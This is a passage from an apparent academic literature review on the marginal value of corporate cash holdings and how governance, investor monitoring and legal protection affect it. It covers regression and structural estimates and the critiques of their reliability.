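Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith compare only the best-governed and worst-governed thirds of firms, so an error of a few percentage points in the blockholding data will rarely move a firm from one group to the other. But comparing extremes can exaggerate the effect of an ordinary improvement in governance, although they report similar results when they split the firms at the median.

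They also used the older method of comparing firms' market values, this time only for firms with positive excess cash. In outline, the regression is

M/A = b₁X + b₂(X × G) + b₃G + other terms,

where *M/A* is the market-to-book ratio, *X* is excess cash as a share of sales, and *G* is 1 for the best-governed third and 0 for the worst. An increase in *X* adds *b₁* to the ratio at a poorly governed firm and *b₁ + b₂* at a well governed one. These coefficients do not translate directly into dollars, because the regression divides value by assets and cash by sales, but their relative size is informative. The effect of excess cash on value more than doubled between the worst-governed third and the best. The difference was larger among the quarter of firms with the most excess cash. When the researchers measured governance by the holdings of public pension funds, excess cash was worth 75% more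 at the well monitored firms.

This regression includes firm fixed effects, which give each firm its own baseline value. Microsoft, for example, had more excess cash relative to its sales than almost 95% of the sample, and investors valued it highly for its software. In a simple comparison of Microsoft with a steelmaker, some of the software's value would appear to come from the cash. With fixed effects, the regression compares Microsoft in a year when it had more excess cash with Microsoft in a year when it had less.

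A firm's governance changes too slowly for researchers to learn much by tracking it over time, but its excess cash changes every year. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith can therefore test whether a rise in cash adds more to a firm's value when the firm is well governed. Fixed effects remove only lasting differences between firms, so if a firm's prospects improve in the same year that its cash rises, the regression may still attribute the resulting gain in value to the cash.

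A firm's value might also influence its governance, for instance if a board responds to a falling share price by adding takeover defences. To address this, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith held each firm's governance score fixed at its first value or at its average, and good governance still roughly doubled the value of excess cash. They also found that a dollar was worth a great deal to firms with less cash than normal, but that governance had no significant effect on its value. This fits the theory, since a firm that needs outside money will use an extra dollar to replace some of it, whether its governance is strong or weak.

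Taxes probably do not explain the US gap. The weakly governed firms in Harford and colleagues' study favoured buybacks, which are taxed more lightly than dividends, so taxes should, if anything, make a retained dollar worth more at these firms.

Access to finance is a more serious alternative explanation. If all the well governed firms raised outside money and all the others paid cash out, the benchmarks of $1.09 and $0.85 alone would produce a gap of 24 cents, two-thirds of the gap between firms with large and small blockholdings. The published version partly addresses this by letting the value of cash depend on whether a firm seems short of finance.

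Blockholdings are also a crude measure of supervision, because a fund with a large stake may give the firm little attention. Ward, Yin and Zeng, in *Institutional Investor Monitoring Motivation and the Marginal Value of Cash*, measure attention by a firm's importance in its investors' portfolios. They rank the stocks in each institution's portfolio by value and, for each firm, add up the stakes of the institutions that have it in their top tenth. In 67,404 firm-years of US data from 1995 to 2015, a dollar of cash was worth 9.2 cents more when this measure was one standard deviation higher. Total institutional ownership and blockholdings had no significant positive effect once the regression included this measure. Stakes held by institutions for which the firm was a minor investment were associated with a lower value of cash.

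Investors may put the most money into firms whose prospects make cash valuable. Ward and colleagues address this by using the yearly revision of the Russell stock indexes. When a firm moves from one index to another, funds that track the indexes have to change their holdings whatever they think of the firm's prospects. The result held in this test and in both halves of the period.

Ward and colleagues found a link between investors' attention and the value of cash both at firms that were raising money and at firms that were paying it out. They see this as a strength, because Halford and colleagues had found that the results for takeover defences and blockholdings were not robust to such a split. But the result fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that supervision should not affect the value of an extra dollar at a firm that raises outside money. The measure of attention may be picking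 up good prospects as well as good supervision.

### Countries where the law protects shareholders poorly

Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2003), in *Do Firms in Countries with Poor Protection of Investor Rights Hold More Cash?*, use a Belgian case to explain why controlling shareholders like companies to hold cash, which is easier to take than a factory. In that case, the controlling shareholder took a large sum from the company's accounts, and the court did not order its return when the other shareholders sued.

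In their model, a controlling owner has a share *α* of the company and takes a fraction *γ* of its cash. Disguising the theft costs the company ½*bγ*² for each dollar of cash it holds, where *b* is higher in countries with better institutions. Taking more also reduces the value of the owner's own shares, so the owner stops at

γ = (1 − α)/(αb).

Each dollar of cash is then worth 1 − *γ* − ½*bγ*² to the other shareholders. Suppose the owner has half the shares. In a country with weak institutions, where *b* is 4, the owner takes 25 cents of each dollar and disguising this costs another 12.5 cents, which leaves 62.5 cents. Where *b* is 40, the owner takes 2.5 cents, and the dollar is worth about 96 cents.

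This prediction helps separate two explanations of why firms in such countries hold more cash. If they hold it because these countries are unstable and outside finance is hard to get, cash should be especially valuable there, with each dollar worth at least a dollar to shareholders. The same is true if firms need cash to pay corrupt officials, because a firm that serves its shareholders would pay bribes only when they made it more profitable. Only the theory that controlling owners take the cash predicts a value below a dollar.

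Pinkowitz and colleagues estimated the value of cash held by firms in 35 countries from 1988 to 1999, using a version of the market-value regression that Pinkowitz and Williamson had applied to US firms. A dollar of cash was worth less than $0.65 in countries below the median for institutional quality and about $1 in countries above it. The published paper, Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006), *Does the Contribution of Corporate Cash Holdings and Dividends to Firm Value*, found the same pattern in several versions of the regression. Frésard and Salva (2009), in *The Value of Excess Cash and Corporate Governance*, report that paper's estimates as $0.39 in countries that give shareholders few legal rights and $1.17 in countries that give them many.

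Poor access to finance cannot explain this gap, because it would raise the value of cash in the weaker countries. Taxes alone could produce it only if shareholders there lost about 60% of every payout while shareholders elsewhere lost nothing. Growth prospects are harder to rule out, because countries with weak institutions tend to grow more slowly, and Pinkowitz and Williamson had found that cash was worth much less at slow-growing US firms. The regression includes each firm's past and future growth, but these measures may not capture everything investors expect of a country's economy.

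In *Cash Holdings and Corporate Governance Around the World*, Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) compared firms as well as countries, scoring the governance of 1,875 firms in 46 countries on up to 64 features, including boards, executive pay and financial disclosure. Cash added to a firm's market value only if the firm was comparatively well governed. All the data are from 2007, when the financial crisis was starting and cash may have been unusually valuable. Ammann and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, since managers who are short of money have less chance to waste it.

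### Insiders who control the votes

In the US studies a large shareholder is usually an outside fund that can put pressure on managers, but in many other countries the largest shareholder is the manager or the manager's family. Kalcheva and Lins found that managers and their families controlled the largest block of votes in 54% of their 5,102 firms, using data mostly from around 1996.

Kalcheva and Lins scored national law from 0 to 5 and looked separately at the countries below 4. In those countries, a dollar of cash was worth $0.76 to outside shareholders in general but only $0.39 if managers were the largest blockholder. These values depend on an unusual conversion, in which Kalcheva and Lins divided their regression coefficients by the average ratio of market value to assets, 1.37. Pinkowitz and Williamson had read such coefficients directly as dollars, which would make the values about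 $1.04 and $0.54. With either method, cash is worth about half as much where managers are the largest blockholder.

In countries with strong legal protection, managers' control did not reduce the value of cash. The estimated effect was positive, but it depended on Japanese firms and was not significant without them. The lack of a negative effect suggests that good law can substitute for supervision inside the firm, but it is hard to reconcile with Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, who found large differences in the value of cash between US firms. The studies' different measures may explain part of the disagreement. A US manager with many takeover defences may own few shares and so lose little when the price falls, while a family with 50% of the votes may also own nearly half the company. Kalcheva and Lins had no consistent data on how much managers owned, so they could measure managers' power to misuse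 cash but not how much managers would lose by doing so.

Because managers' control varies from firm to firm within a country, this comparison depends less than the previous one on national taxes and capital markets. But it covers a single year, so the researchers could not use firm fixed effects to remove lasting differences between family firms and others. They controlled for size, debt, profitability, capital spending and industry, and acknowledged that firms with good prospects might hold cash to fund them. If managers keep control mostly in firms with limited prospects, some of the gap reflects those prospects.

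Evidence on dividends supports the agency explanation. Firms controlled by their managers had higher market values if they paid dividends where the law was weak. Ammann and colleagues also found that poorly governed firms could benefit from holding cash if they paid out a relatively large share of their profits. A regular dividend leaves insiders with less cash to take, although it may also be a sign that the firm is profitable.

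Other large shareholders may restrain a controlling owner, or they may collude with the owner and share the proceeds. Attig, El Ghoul and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Multiple Large Shareholders and the Value of Cash Holdings*, using 2,723 firms in 22 Asian and European countries in 1999, each with a shareholder who had more than 10% of the votes. Excess cash was worth more if at least one other shareholder also had more than 10%, and worth more again if the second and third largest shareholders together had nearly as many votes as the largest. The effect was stronger in family firms. This evidence suggests that large shareholders restrain each other more often than they collude, but Attig and colleagues warn that factors missing from their regression could have influenced the result.

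Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied 503 US dual-class firms, whose insiders have extra votes, between 1995 and 2003. Insiders had on average 67% of the votes but 39% of the shares. For each firm, the researchers divided the insiders' percentage of votes by their percentage of shares and added this ratio to Faulkender and Wang's regression, as Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith had done with their governance measures.

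A dollar of cash was worth 3.7 cents less for each extra point on the ratio of an insider's votes to their shares, or about 8 cents less for each standard deviation. An insider with 60% of the votes and 15% of the shares has a ratio of 4, compared with 1 for an insider whose votes match their shares, so the estimate implies that a dollar is worth 11 cents less under the first insider. Such extreme cases are uncommon, and a dollar is worth only 4 cents less at the 75th percentile of the ratio than at the 25th.

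The estimate is also uncertain, since a result this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if there were no effect. It holds whether the researchers compare a firm's shares with others in its industry or with shares of similar size and valuation. They also allow for the firm's cash and debt, and for whether it seems short of finance. But they don't include firm fixed effects, so insiders may keep the most votes relative to their shares at firms whose cash is less valuable for other reasons. Other findings make misuse more plausible, since chief executives were paid more and the stock market reacted worse to acquisitions where insiders had more votes relative to their shares.

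### Foreign firms that list in the United States

A firm can place itself under stricter rules by listing its shares in another country. Frésard and Salva used such listings to study the value of excess cash at firms from 44 countries between 1989 and 2005. Their sample had 868 firms that had entered the US market and 11,554 that had not.

Firms can enter the US market in several ways. Those that list on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange become subject to US disclosure rules, enforcement by the securities regulator and shareholder lawsuits. Firms whose shares trade over the counter, through dealers, avoid most of these obligations but may still attract American analysts and investors. Firms can also sell shares privately to large institutions, with few legal consequences.

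A dollar of excess cash was worth $0.59 at firms that had not entered the US capital market and about $1.50 at firms that had, a premium of 91 cents. The premium was $1.02 for firms listed on an exchange and smaller for those traded over the counter. Firms that sold shares privately had no premium. This pattern is consistent with stricter rules making investors more confident that managers would use the cash well. The premium was also larger for firms from countries with weak shareholder protection and for firms that more analysts followed after they listed.

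However, firms choose to list, often because they have projects to pay for. The firms in the sample raised on average 70% more capital after entering the US market. Easier access to finance should make a firm's own cash less valuable, but better projects should make it more valuable.

Frésard and Salva therefore looked separately at firms that did not raise more capital after they listed. The premium for an exchange listing fell to 54 cents, about half the original figure, and the premium for over-the-counter trading fell to 40 cents and was only marginally significant. They regard 54 cents as the cleaner estimate. It may still be too high, because this group would include firms that pay for new projects with their own cash, and those firms have good reason to value another dollar.

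Their evidence on timing is stronger. Before a firm entered the US market, investors valued its excess cash no differently from that of firms that never did. The value rose after entry and fell somewhat in later years, but it was still higher more than three years on, for both exchange listings and over-the-counter trading. A lasting difference between the two groups of firms would also have appeared before entry. If firms' prospects began to improve at about the time they entered, that could still explain part of the rise.

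One of Frésard and Salva's checks casts doubt on their dollar figures. They applied the same method to US firms and estimated that a dollar of excess cash was worth $2.34. A firm's cash would be worth that much only if the firm lost more than half of any money it raised. Frésard and Salva find it reassuring that cash at foreign firms was never worth more than this, and that cash at exchange-listed firms was worth close to it. But if the method gives too high a value for ordinary US firms, the $1.50 for firms that entered the US market is probably too high as well.

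### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates in dollars. Frésard and Salva's figures are for excess cash, and the others are for cash in general.

| Study | Firms | What differs between them | Value where owners have less power | Value where owners have more power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | US, 1990–2003 | Number of takeover defences | $0.42 | $1.54 (2005 draft) |
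| Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | US, 1990–2003 | Size of institutional blockholdings | $0.88 | $1.23 (2005 draft) |
| Pinkowitz and colleagues, 2003 version | 35 countries, 1988–1999 | Quality of national institutions | Less than $0.65 | About $1 |
| Pinkowitz and colleagues, 2006 version | Several countries | Shareholders' legal rights | $0.39 | $1.17 |
| Kalcheva and Lins | Countries with weak shareholder protection, about 1996 | Whether managers are the largest blockholder | $0.39 | $0.76 |
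| Frésard and Salva | 44 countries outside the US, 1989–2005 | Whether the firm has entered the US market | $0.59 | $1.50 |
| Masulis and colleagues | US dual-class firms, 1995–2003 | Insiders' votes relative to their shares | $0.08 less per standard deviation | |
| Ward and colleagues | US, 1995–2015 | Stakes of investors for whom the firm is a major holding | | $0.09 more per standard deviation |

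In every row, cash is worth less where owners have less power over the people who control it. The measures of power range from national law to the size of a fund's stake, and most are largely unrelated. Poor prospects might explain the result for slow-growing countries, and differences in access to finance the result for US blockholders, but neither explains all the rows equally well.

The studies agree much less about the size of the difference. The last two rows look small partly because they use a different scale. If a measure follows a bell curve, the average firm in its top third is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average firm in its bottom third. Ward and colleagues' estimate would then mean a gap of about 20 cents, whereas Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found gaps of 36 cents for blockholdings and $1.16 for takeover defences. For US firms, 20 to 40 cents is therefore more plausible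 than a dollar, and some of that gap probably reflects differences in prospects and access to finance.

Gaps are probably larger in countries with weak legal protection. Both studies of those countries found values as low as $0.39, and stories such as the Belgian one make outright theft a realistic concern. Some of the missing value is not lost, because it goes to controlling owners who take money at the other shareholders' expense.

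The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Kalcheva and Lins took much of their ownership data from the same sources as Attig and colleagues, and all the international studies used the same database of company accounts. Every estimate comes from a regression that either compares firms' market values or relates a year's share return to that year's change in cash, so an error in either method would affect several of the studies.

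## Whether the estimated discounts are real

Two groups of economists have argued that the regression behind most US estimates does not measure the value of a dollar of cash. Halford and colleagues reran several well-known studies and got implausible values for a dollar of cash. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the regression measures the value of a newly earned dollar, which is also news about the company's future profits. They replaced the regression with a mathematical model of a self-interested manager. In the model's 2022 version, the manager's self-interest causes an average loss of only about one cent per dollar.

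### Rerunning the US governance test

Halford and colleagues began with Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's test of whether a dollar is worth more at well governed firms. They used the same regression, years and two measures of governance.

| Governance measure | Version | Years | Poorly governed | Well governed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences | Published in 2007 | 1990–2003 | $0.42 | $1.62 | $1.20 |
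| Takeover defences | Rerun, extreme values limited | 1990–2003 | $0.88 | $1.23 | $0.35 |
| Takeover defences | Rerun, extreme values limited | 1990–2006 | $0.93 | $1.27 | $0.34 |
| Takeover defences | Rerun, extreme values kept | 1990–2003 | $0.86 | $1.63 | $0.77 |
| Blockholdings | Published in 2007 | 1990–2003 | $0.88 | $1.27 | $0.39 |
| Blockholdings | Rerun, extreme values limited | 1990–2003 | $1.22 | $1.37 | $0.15 |
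| Blockholdings | Rerun, extreme values limited | 1980–2011 | $1.11 | $1.12 | $0.02 |
| Blockholdings | Rerun, extreme values kept | 1990–2003 | $1.54 | $1.49 | −$0.05 |

The gap for takeover defences is statistically significant in every version, but its size ranges from 34 cents to 77 cents in the reruns. The gap for blockholdings is only marginally significant for the original years and disappears over the longer period.

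The rerun also changes which firms look unusual. At firms with many takeover defences, the estimated value of a dollar rises from $0.42 to $0.88, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar and close to the $0.85 benchmark for well-run firms that pay cash out. The $1.23 estimate for well governed firms is now the one that doesn't fit the benchmarks, because it implies that these firms lose about 19 cents of every dollar they raise from outside. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from unexplained high values at well governed firms, so it is weak evidence that investors expect the other firms to misuse cash.

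### How a few extreme firms change the answer

Suppose a small drug company has shares worth $20 million. It licenses its only drug to a competitor for $40 million in cash, and its shares rise to $140 million. The shares gained $120 million in a year when cash rose by $40 million, so this firm alone suggests that a dollar of cash is worth $3. A regression gives such firms great weight because it penalises large errors far more than small ones.

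Researchers often limit this influence by winsorizing, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith reported replacing every value beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles with the value at that percentile. Halford and colleagues could get close to the published $1.62 only when they skipped this step. Even then, they could not reproduce the $0.42, and they had more observations than the original study for reasons they could not find.

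They lean towards keeping extreme values, because studies of share returns usually do and because the exact size of the estimate matters here. The case for limiting them is that a handful of firms like the drug company should not determine the estimated value of cash at thousands of others. Both choices are defensible, but the gap for takeover defences is more than twice as large under one as under the other, so the regression gives no dependable dollar figure for it.

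Sorting firms by their need for money does not settle the matter either, because the results depend on how extreme values are treated. Halford and colleagues used Faulkender and Wang's method to separate firms that raise money from firms that pay cash out. When extreme values were kept, takeover defences mattered only at firms that were likely to be raising money, where a dollar was worth $2.60 with few defences and $1.28 with many. When extreme values were limited, defences mattered only at firms that were likely to be paying cash out, where the figures were $1.70 and $0.87. Governance ought to matter at firms that pay cash out, but $1.70 is twice the benchmark for them. These groups contain only 345 and 493 firm-years, so the estimates are imprecise.

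### A dollar gained and a dollar lost

Halford and colleagues also devised a test that does not depend on any benchmark. If shareholders value one more dollar of a firm's cash at 90 cents, the total value of the shares should rise by 90 cents when the firm gains a dollar and fall by the same amount when it loses one. To test this "equality proposition", they split 129,530 firm-years from 1972 to 2017 into those in which cash rose and those in which it fell, and ran the regression on each group.

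A dollar was worth $1.07 in years when cash rose and $0.15 in years when it fell. With extreme values limited, the figures were $1.02 and $0.43. Taken literally, the first two figures would mean that a firm could gain a dollar one year, lose it the next, and end up worth 92 cents more.

Firms that gain cash may differ from firms that lose it, so Halford and colleagues also looked at firms that gained cash one year and lost it the next, or the reverse. When the gain came first, shareholders valued a dollar at $1.20 that year and $0.14 the next. When the loss came first, the value rose from $0.16 to $1.17.

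In the data, the firms that started with the most cash did not have the worst share returns in years when cash fell. This counts against one possible defense of the method, that the value of a dollar really did change within the year, perhaps because the firm no longer needed outside money. If it had, all the cash the firm already held would also have lost most of its value, and the firms with the most cash should have had the worst returns.

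A better defence is that share prices respond only to surprises. Faulkender and Wang also used estimates of the unexpected part of each change in cash. When Halford and colleagues did the same, a dollar was worth $0.85 in years when cash rose and $0.61 in years when it fell. They describe the result as similar to the earlier one, and the 24-cent gap is still statistically significant. But the gap was 92 cents before (or 59 with extreme values limited), so a large part of the failure may come from treating expected changes in cash as news.

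Halford and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by looking only at firms whose cash changed by less than 1% of the market value of their shares. Such firms probably did not have a dramatic year, so changes in their share prices should depend less on other news. In the 28,433 firm-years that qualified, the estimated value of a dollar was $3.15, or $3.33 with extreme values limited. Sorting these firms by their need for money gave estimates from −$1.82 to $6.66.

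Small changes in cash probably make the error worse because the regression divides by them. Suppose two companies are each worth $500 million, and one adds $2.5 million of cash while the other loses $2.5 million, a difference of $5 million. The first has a slightly better year for reasons unrelated to its cash balance, and its shares return three percentage points more, which is worth $15 million. A regression that doesn't control for those reasons attributes the whole $15 million to the $5 million difference in cash, or $3 per dollar. If the difference in cash had been $100 million, the same $15 million would have added only 15 cents per dollar to the estimate.

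### News that arrives with the cash

All these failures probably occur because the regression omits events that change both a firm's cash and its share price. The drug company's shares, for example, rose because investors learned that a competitor would pay $40 million for its drug and might sell a lot of it.

Omitted information could also explain why cash seems to be worth so little in years when it falls. Suppose one firm spends $10 million on a factory that investors think is worth $20 million, while another uses up $10 million in a failing business. The first firm's shares rise and the second's fall. The regression includes changes in non-cash assets, which account for the factory's cost but not for the extra $10 million that investors think it is worth. When the regression averages the two firms, a large fall in cash seems to have little effect on share prices.

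Faulkender and Wang's regression combines share sales, buybacks, borrowing and repayments into one net figure, although firms tend to sell shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low. Halford and colleagues tried to add some of the missing information by splitting this figure into its four parts. This reduced the gap between the value of a dollar in years when cash rose and in years when it fell only from 92 cents to 74, and the estimate for small changes in cash was still above $3. Leaving out firms with takeovers or large share sales and buybacks also narrowed the gap, but in some tests the value was still up to three times as high in years when cash rose, so the bias that Halford and colleagues had shown remained.

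The bias matters even to researchers who care only about the difference between two groups of firms. Halford and colleagues point out that a rise from $0.60 to $0.70 suggests that managers waste less, while a rise from $1.20 to $1.30 suggests that the firm finds it harder to raise money. By this reasoning, the estimates for firms that raise money, $2.60 at well governed firms and $1.28 at poorly governed ones, would mean that the well governed firms have much more trouble getting finance, which contradicts most other research.

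This argument also has a flaw, because it relies on estimated levels that have been shown to be wrong. If the bias adds 40 cents to every estimate, a measured rise from $1.20 to $1.30 with better governance is really a rise from $0.80 to $0.90, which is an improvement. The difference between two groups is reliable if the bias is the same in both, but nobody has shown that it is the same for well and poorly governed firms.

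### Cash and cash flow

Dasgupta and colleagues trace the bias to an accounting identity. All the money a firm gets in a year has to go somewhere, so

cash flow + net outside finance = change in non-cash assets + change in cash + dividends.

Suppose a firm's business brings in $50 million and it raises $10 million from outside. It spends $40 million on equipment, pays $5 million in dividends and adds the remaining $15 million to its cash. The regression compares this firm with others that have the same outside finance, the same change in non-cash assets and the same dividends. If one of them added $16 million to its cash, its business must have brought in $51 million. The coefficient on the change in cash is therefore the value of one more dollar of cash flow.

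A one-time dollar of cash is worth about a dollar to a firm, but a dollar from a new customer may be worth more, because the customer may come back. If two-thirds of an extra dollar of cash flow recurs the next year, two-thirds of that the year after, and so on, the extra dollars add up to $3 before discounting. The total value of the shares would then rise by far more than the one dollar the firm has received so far.

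Dasgupta and colleagues checked the identity on 116,946 firm-years of real data. When they replaced the change in cash with cash flow, the coefficient fell only from 0.967 to 0.955. Adding cash flow as a control would not solve the problem, because the other variables already determine it almost exactly. The coefficient was also about 10 cents higher at firms whose productivity shocks lasted longer, as expected if it includes news about future profits.

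They then generated artificial firms from a model in which they could calculate the true value of cash, and ran a version of the regression on them. The regression estimated the value of a dollar at $3.09, when the true average was $0.96. When they made shocks to profits less persistent, the estimate fell to $1.30, and when shocks lasted only one year, to $0.94, although the true value hardly changed.

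The $3.09 exaggerates how badly the usual method performs. Faulkender and Wang's regression includes the change in earnings from the previous year, which captures much of the news about future profits. Dasgupta and colleagues instead included the previous year's earnings, in order to show that cash and cash flow are interchangeable. In their artificial data, this year's earnings equal the cash added plus investment plus net payout, so one version converts into the other:

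last year's earnings = (cash added + investment + net payout) − change in earnings.

The coefficient on last year's earnings was −2.297, so substituting the right-hand side gives a coefficient on cash of 3.094 − 2.297 = 0.797. With the control that Faulkender and Wang used, the estimate for the same artificial firms would therefore have been about $0.80, which is 16 cents too low instead of more than $2 too high. It would be 13 cents too low with less persistent shocks and almost right with shocks that last one year.

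An error of 16 cents is still as large as the whole gap for blockholdings in the rerun. Real data are also messier than the simulated data, because reported earnings differ from cash flow and investors learn about future profits from many sources besides the accounts. The regression does not isolate the value of cash, as the identity shows, but the simulation is not evidence that the usual estimates are far off.

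### A model of the manager's choices

Another way to estimate the value of cash is structural estimation. Researchers model what a manager wants, work out how much cash that manager would keep, and adjust the assumptions until the model's firms resemble real ones. Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, built a model in which the manager's interests differ from the shareholders' because the manager owns only a small part of the firm, earns more when the firm is bigger, and takes perquisites, which are private benefits at the firm's expense. They found that perquisites had a critical effect on how much cash firms kept, and that pay linked to size mattered less.

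Dasgupta and colleagues adapted this model and fitted it to 14,283 firm-years from 1993 to 2017. In their version, a manager learns each year how productive the firm is, then decides how much to invest and how much cash to keep.

- **Ownership** gives her 5.1% of everything shareholders receive. This figure is the average stake of the five best-paid executives, including their stock options.
- **A bonus** gives her 0.935% of the firm's operating profit.
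- **Diversion** gives her 0.0078% of the firm's profit and cash each year. On $100 million of cash, that is $7,800.

The researchers took the ownership figure from pay data. They estimated the other two, along with the cost of raising money and some operating costs, by finding the values that made simulated firms best match 12 averages and variances of real firms' cash ratios, investment, market-to-book ratios and other measures.

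When a firm is paying out some cash, the manager's choice of how much to keep determines what the last dollar kept is worth to shareholders. She gets 5.1 cents of each extra dollar paid out, so she keeps cash until the last dollar kept is also worth 5.1 cents to her. At the average firm, about 0.07 cents of this comes from her bonus and from diversion. The other 5.03 cents come from her stake, so the last dollar kept adds only about 98.7 cents to the value of the shares.

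At a firm that is raising money, the starting point is $1.026 instead of a dollar, because the estimated cost of outside finance is 2.6 cents per dollar. The general formula is

value to shareholders = 1 + cost of outside finance (if the firm is raising money) − bonus loss − diversion loss.

Before these losses, the average value is $1.018, which implies that firms were raising money in about seven out of ten years. The bonus reduces this by 0.85 cents, because the manager invests extra cash partly to raise the profit that determines her bonus. Diversion reduces it by another 0.48 cents. (The draft's text gives these two figures the other way round from its tables.) This leaves an average value to shareholders of $1.005.

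These figures come from the 2022 draft. The published version, by Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), reverses the draft's result for firms with a lot of cash and its finding that a dollar is worth more at firms with a lot of capital. It also finds that the value of cash first rises and then falls as debt increases, whereas the draft's model did not distinguish between debt and shares. The two versions use the same approach but give different answers about which firms value cash most, so structural estimates also depend heavily on the researchers' choices.

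### One manager for 2,028 firms

A loss of 1.3 cents is far smaller than any governance discount in the regressions. But the model's assumptions keep its estimates close to a dollar. For firms that pay cash out or raise money, it sets the value before losses at $1 or $1.026, depending on which they did that year. It also leaves out taxes on payouts, on the assumption that payouts have benefits that roughly cancel the tax. Its estimates can then fall far below a dollar only if the estimated bonus or diversion is large.

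In the model, every manager also has the same 5.1% stake and the same taste for diversion, so losses vary only with a firm's capital, cash and productivity. If 95 firms in every 100 lost 0.3 cents per dollar and the other five lost 20 cents, the average loss would be about 1.3 cents, as in the draft, but the model could not identify the five bad firms. Westermann (2017), in *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle*, used a different model in which managers' private benefits vary between firms, and firms in the upper half of that distribution accounted for the changes in total agency costs over time.

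Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show how to estimate the model separately for smaller groups of firms, as they did for firms in industries where the government had sharply cut import tariffs. Foreign competition should discipline managers, and estimated diversion did fall by about a third after the cuts. But the resulting loss fell only from 0.35 to 0.27 cents per dollar, and the value of cash to shareholders did not change significantly. The estimated bonus in this group was about 1.9% of profit, twice the figure for the full sample, so firms do differ in ways that a single set of parameters doesn't capture.

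Another check compared firms that brought foreign profits home under the 2004 tax break with firms that considered doing so but did not. The first group should have needed cash more, and the model's estimate of the value of their cash was indeed higher, by about 0.4 cents per dollar. Much of this difference reflects how often each group raised outside money, so it is not strong evidence that the model measures misconduct correctly.

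The form of misconduct also matters, because the manager in the model has no reason to hoard cash in order to divert it. She owns so little of the firm that a dollar she diverts is worth as much to her as $19.60 paid out to shareholders. If the firm holds $100 million of cash, the $7,800 she diverts each year is therefore worth as much to her as $153,000 of dividends, but holding the cash inside the firm costs $240,000 a year in extra tax on the interest.

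The manager in the draft's model has little reason to buy a restaurant chain she cannot run, because her bonus depends on profit. But the companies that won large lawsuits in Blanchard and colleagues' study spent about as much on acquisitions as they had received. A manager with the draft's estimated incentives, no good projects and the same windfall would have paid most of it out. If managers mainly destroy value by overpaying for acquisitions, the model leaves out the behavior that would make shareholders discount cash.

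Other assumptions about misconduct lead to much larger estimated losses. In *Testing Dynamic Agency Theory via Structural Estimation*, Nikolov and Schmid (2013) used a model in which investors and managers sign the best possible contract to manage their conflict. They concluded that the conflict had to be substantial to explain how large public firms finance themselves and invest. Structural models are more explicit than regressions about why managers and shareholders disagree, but they can measure only the kinds of disagreement that researchers build into them.

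### The differences that remain

Faulkender and Wang's finding that cash is worth more at firms with poor access to finance held up in the rerun. Halford and colleagues found that with extreme values limited, a dollar was worth $1.01 to $1.12 at firms that probably had trouble raising money, such as small or young firms, and $0.61 to $0.89 at other firms. The difference was significant in seven of eight comparisons, counting those with extreme values kept and those with them limited. The values are plausible, and Halford and colleagues see no reason in these results to doubt the method. But the bias could still be present, because small and young firms may also have more news in each year's cash.

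Findings about managers' incentives replicated less well. One earlier study found that cash was worth less at firms whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price. In the rerun, this link was significant only when the researchers both limited extreme values and compared the top and bottom thirds of firms. Every estimate of a dollar's value was above $1.20, which would mean that all of these firms were short of money. Masulis and colleagues' result for dual-class firms held in two of three versions but lost its significance when Halford and colleagues limited the extreme values of every variable. Even where it held, the estimated value of a dollar was about $1.71 at firms whose insiders had few extra votes, which is also implausibly high.

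The older method of comparing firms' market values is no more reliable. Halford and colleagues applied the equality test to six versions of it, and only one gave reasonable values that passed. In that version a dollar of excess cash was worth about 25 to 37 cents, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero. With extreme values limited, the estimate was negative, which is implausible for an average listed company. This weakens the comparisons between countries, most of which use some form of the older method. But Halford and colleagues tested it only on US firms, and the gaps between countries are large, so bias could explain them only if it were much stronger in some countries than in others.

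Among US firms, the best surviving result is the gap of about 35 cents between firms with few and many takeover defences. Persistent profits can explain some of this gap. Even if every firm with few defences had persistent productivity shocks and no firm with many defences did, the 10-cent difference that Dasgupta and colleagues found would account for less than a third of it. That limit is rough, because they measured persistence imprecisely and persistence is only one kind of omitted news. The remaining gap of roughly 25 cents may still include differences in growth prospects or access to finance, so it is better treated as an upper limit on the average effect of governance than as an estimate.

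Researchers still use the regression, and some now sort firms by their need for money. Sorting is an improvement, but the equality test still fails in some of the groups. Neither set of critics has produced a corrected version of the regression.

Some evidence from outside the regression supports the direction of the effect. Nikolov and Whited found that managers consumed more perquisites at firms with fewer blockholders and less institutional ownership. They also found that low managerial ownership was a key factor in the long rise in corporate cash, although Bates and colleagues had concluded that agency problems did not explain the rise. Agency problems played little part at small firms, which hold a lot of cash relative to their size.

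## What a discount can tell the owners of a single firm

Even an exact estimate of the governance discount would be an average over thousands of firm-years. A shareholder who wants to know whether one company's managers are likely to waste its cash has only that company's share price to go on, and most of that price reflects things other than cash.

### The discount inside one share price

The average US company in Halford and colleagues' sample held cash equal to 23.7% of the market value of its shares, and the average market value was $1,492 million. A company that matched both averages would hold about $354 million in cash. If investors took 20 cents off each of those dollars because they expected some misuse, its shares would be worth about $71 million, or 4.7%, less. A 40-cent discount would lower their value by 9.5%.

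One company's share price moves much more than this. Even after subtracting the movement of similar shares, a standard deviation of 30% a year is ordinary, and many small companies have a higher one. If investors lost faith in a company's managers and the whole 4.7% came off the price within a year, the chance that the shares did worse than their benchmark that year would rise from 50% to only 56%.

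Researchers can detect an effect of this size because they average over many firms, while the owner of one company sees only one return. If 160 firms all lost 4.7% in this way and their other news was unrelated, their average return would be two standard errors below the benchmark.

An owner could instead compare the price with an estimate of what the company should be worth, but such estimates are too rough. If two analysts require a return of 8%, and one expects payouts to grow by 3% a year forever while the other expects 2%, the first will value the company 20% more highly, a difference four times the size of the discount.

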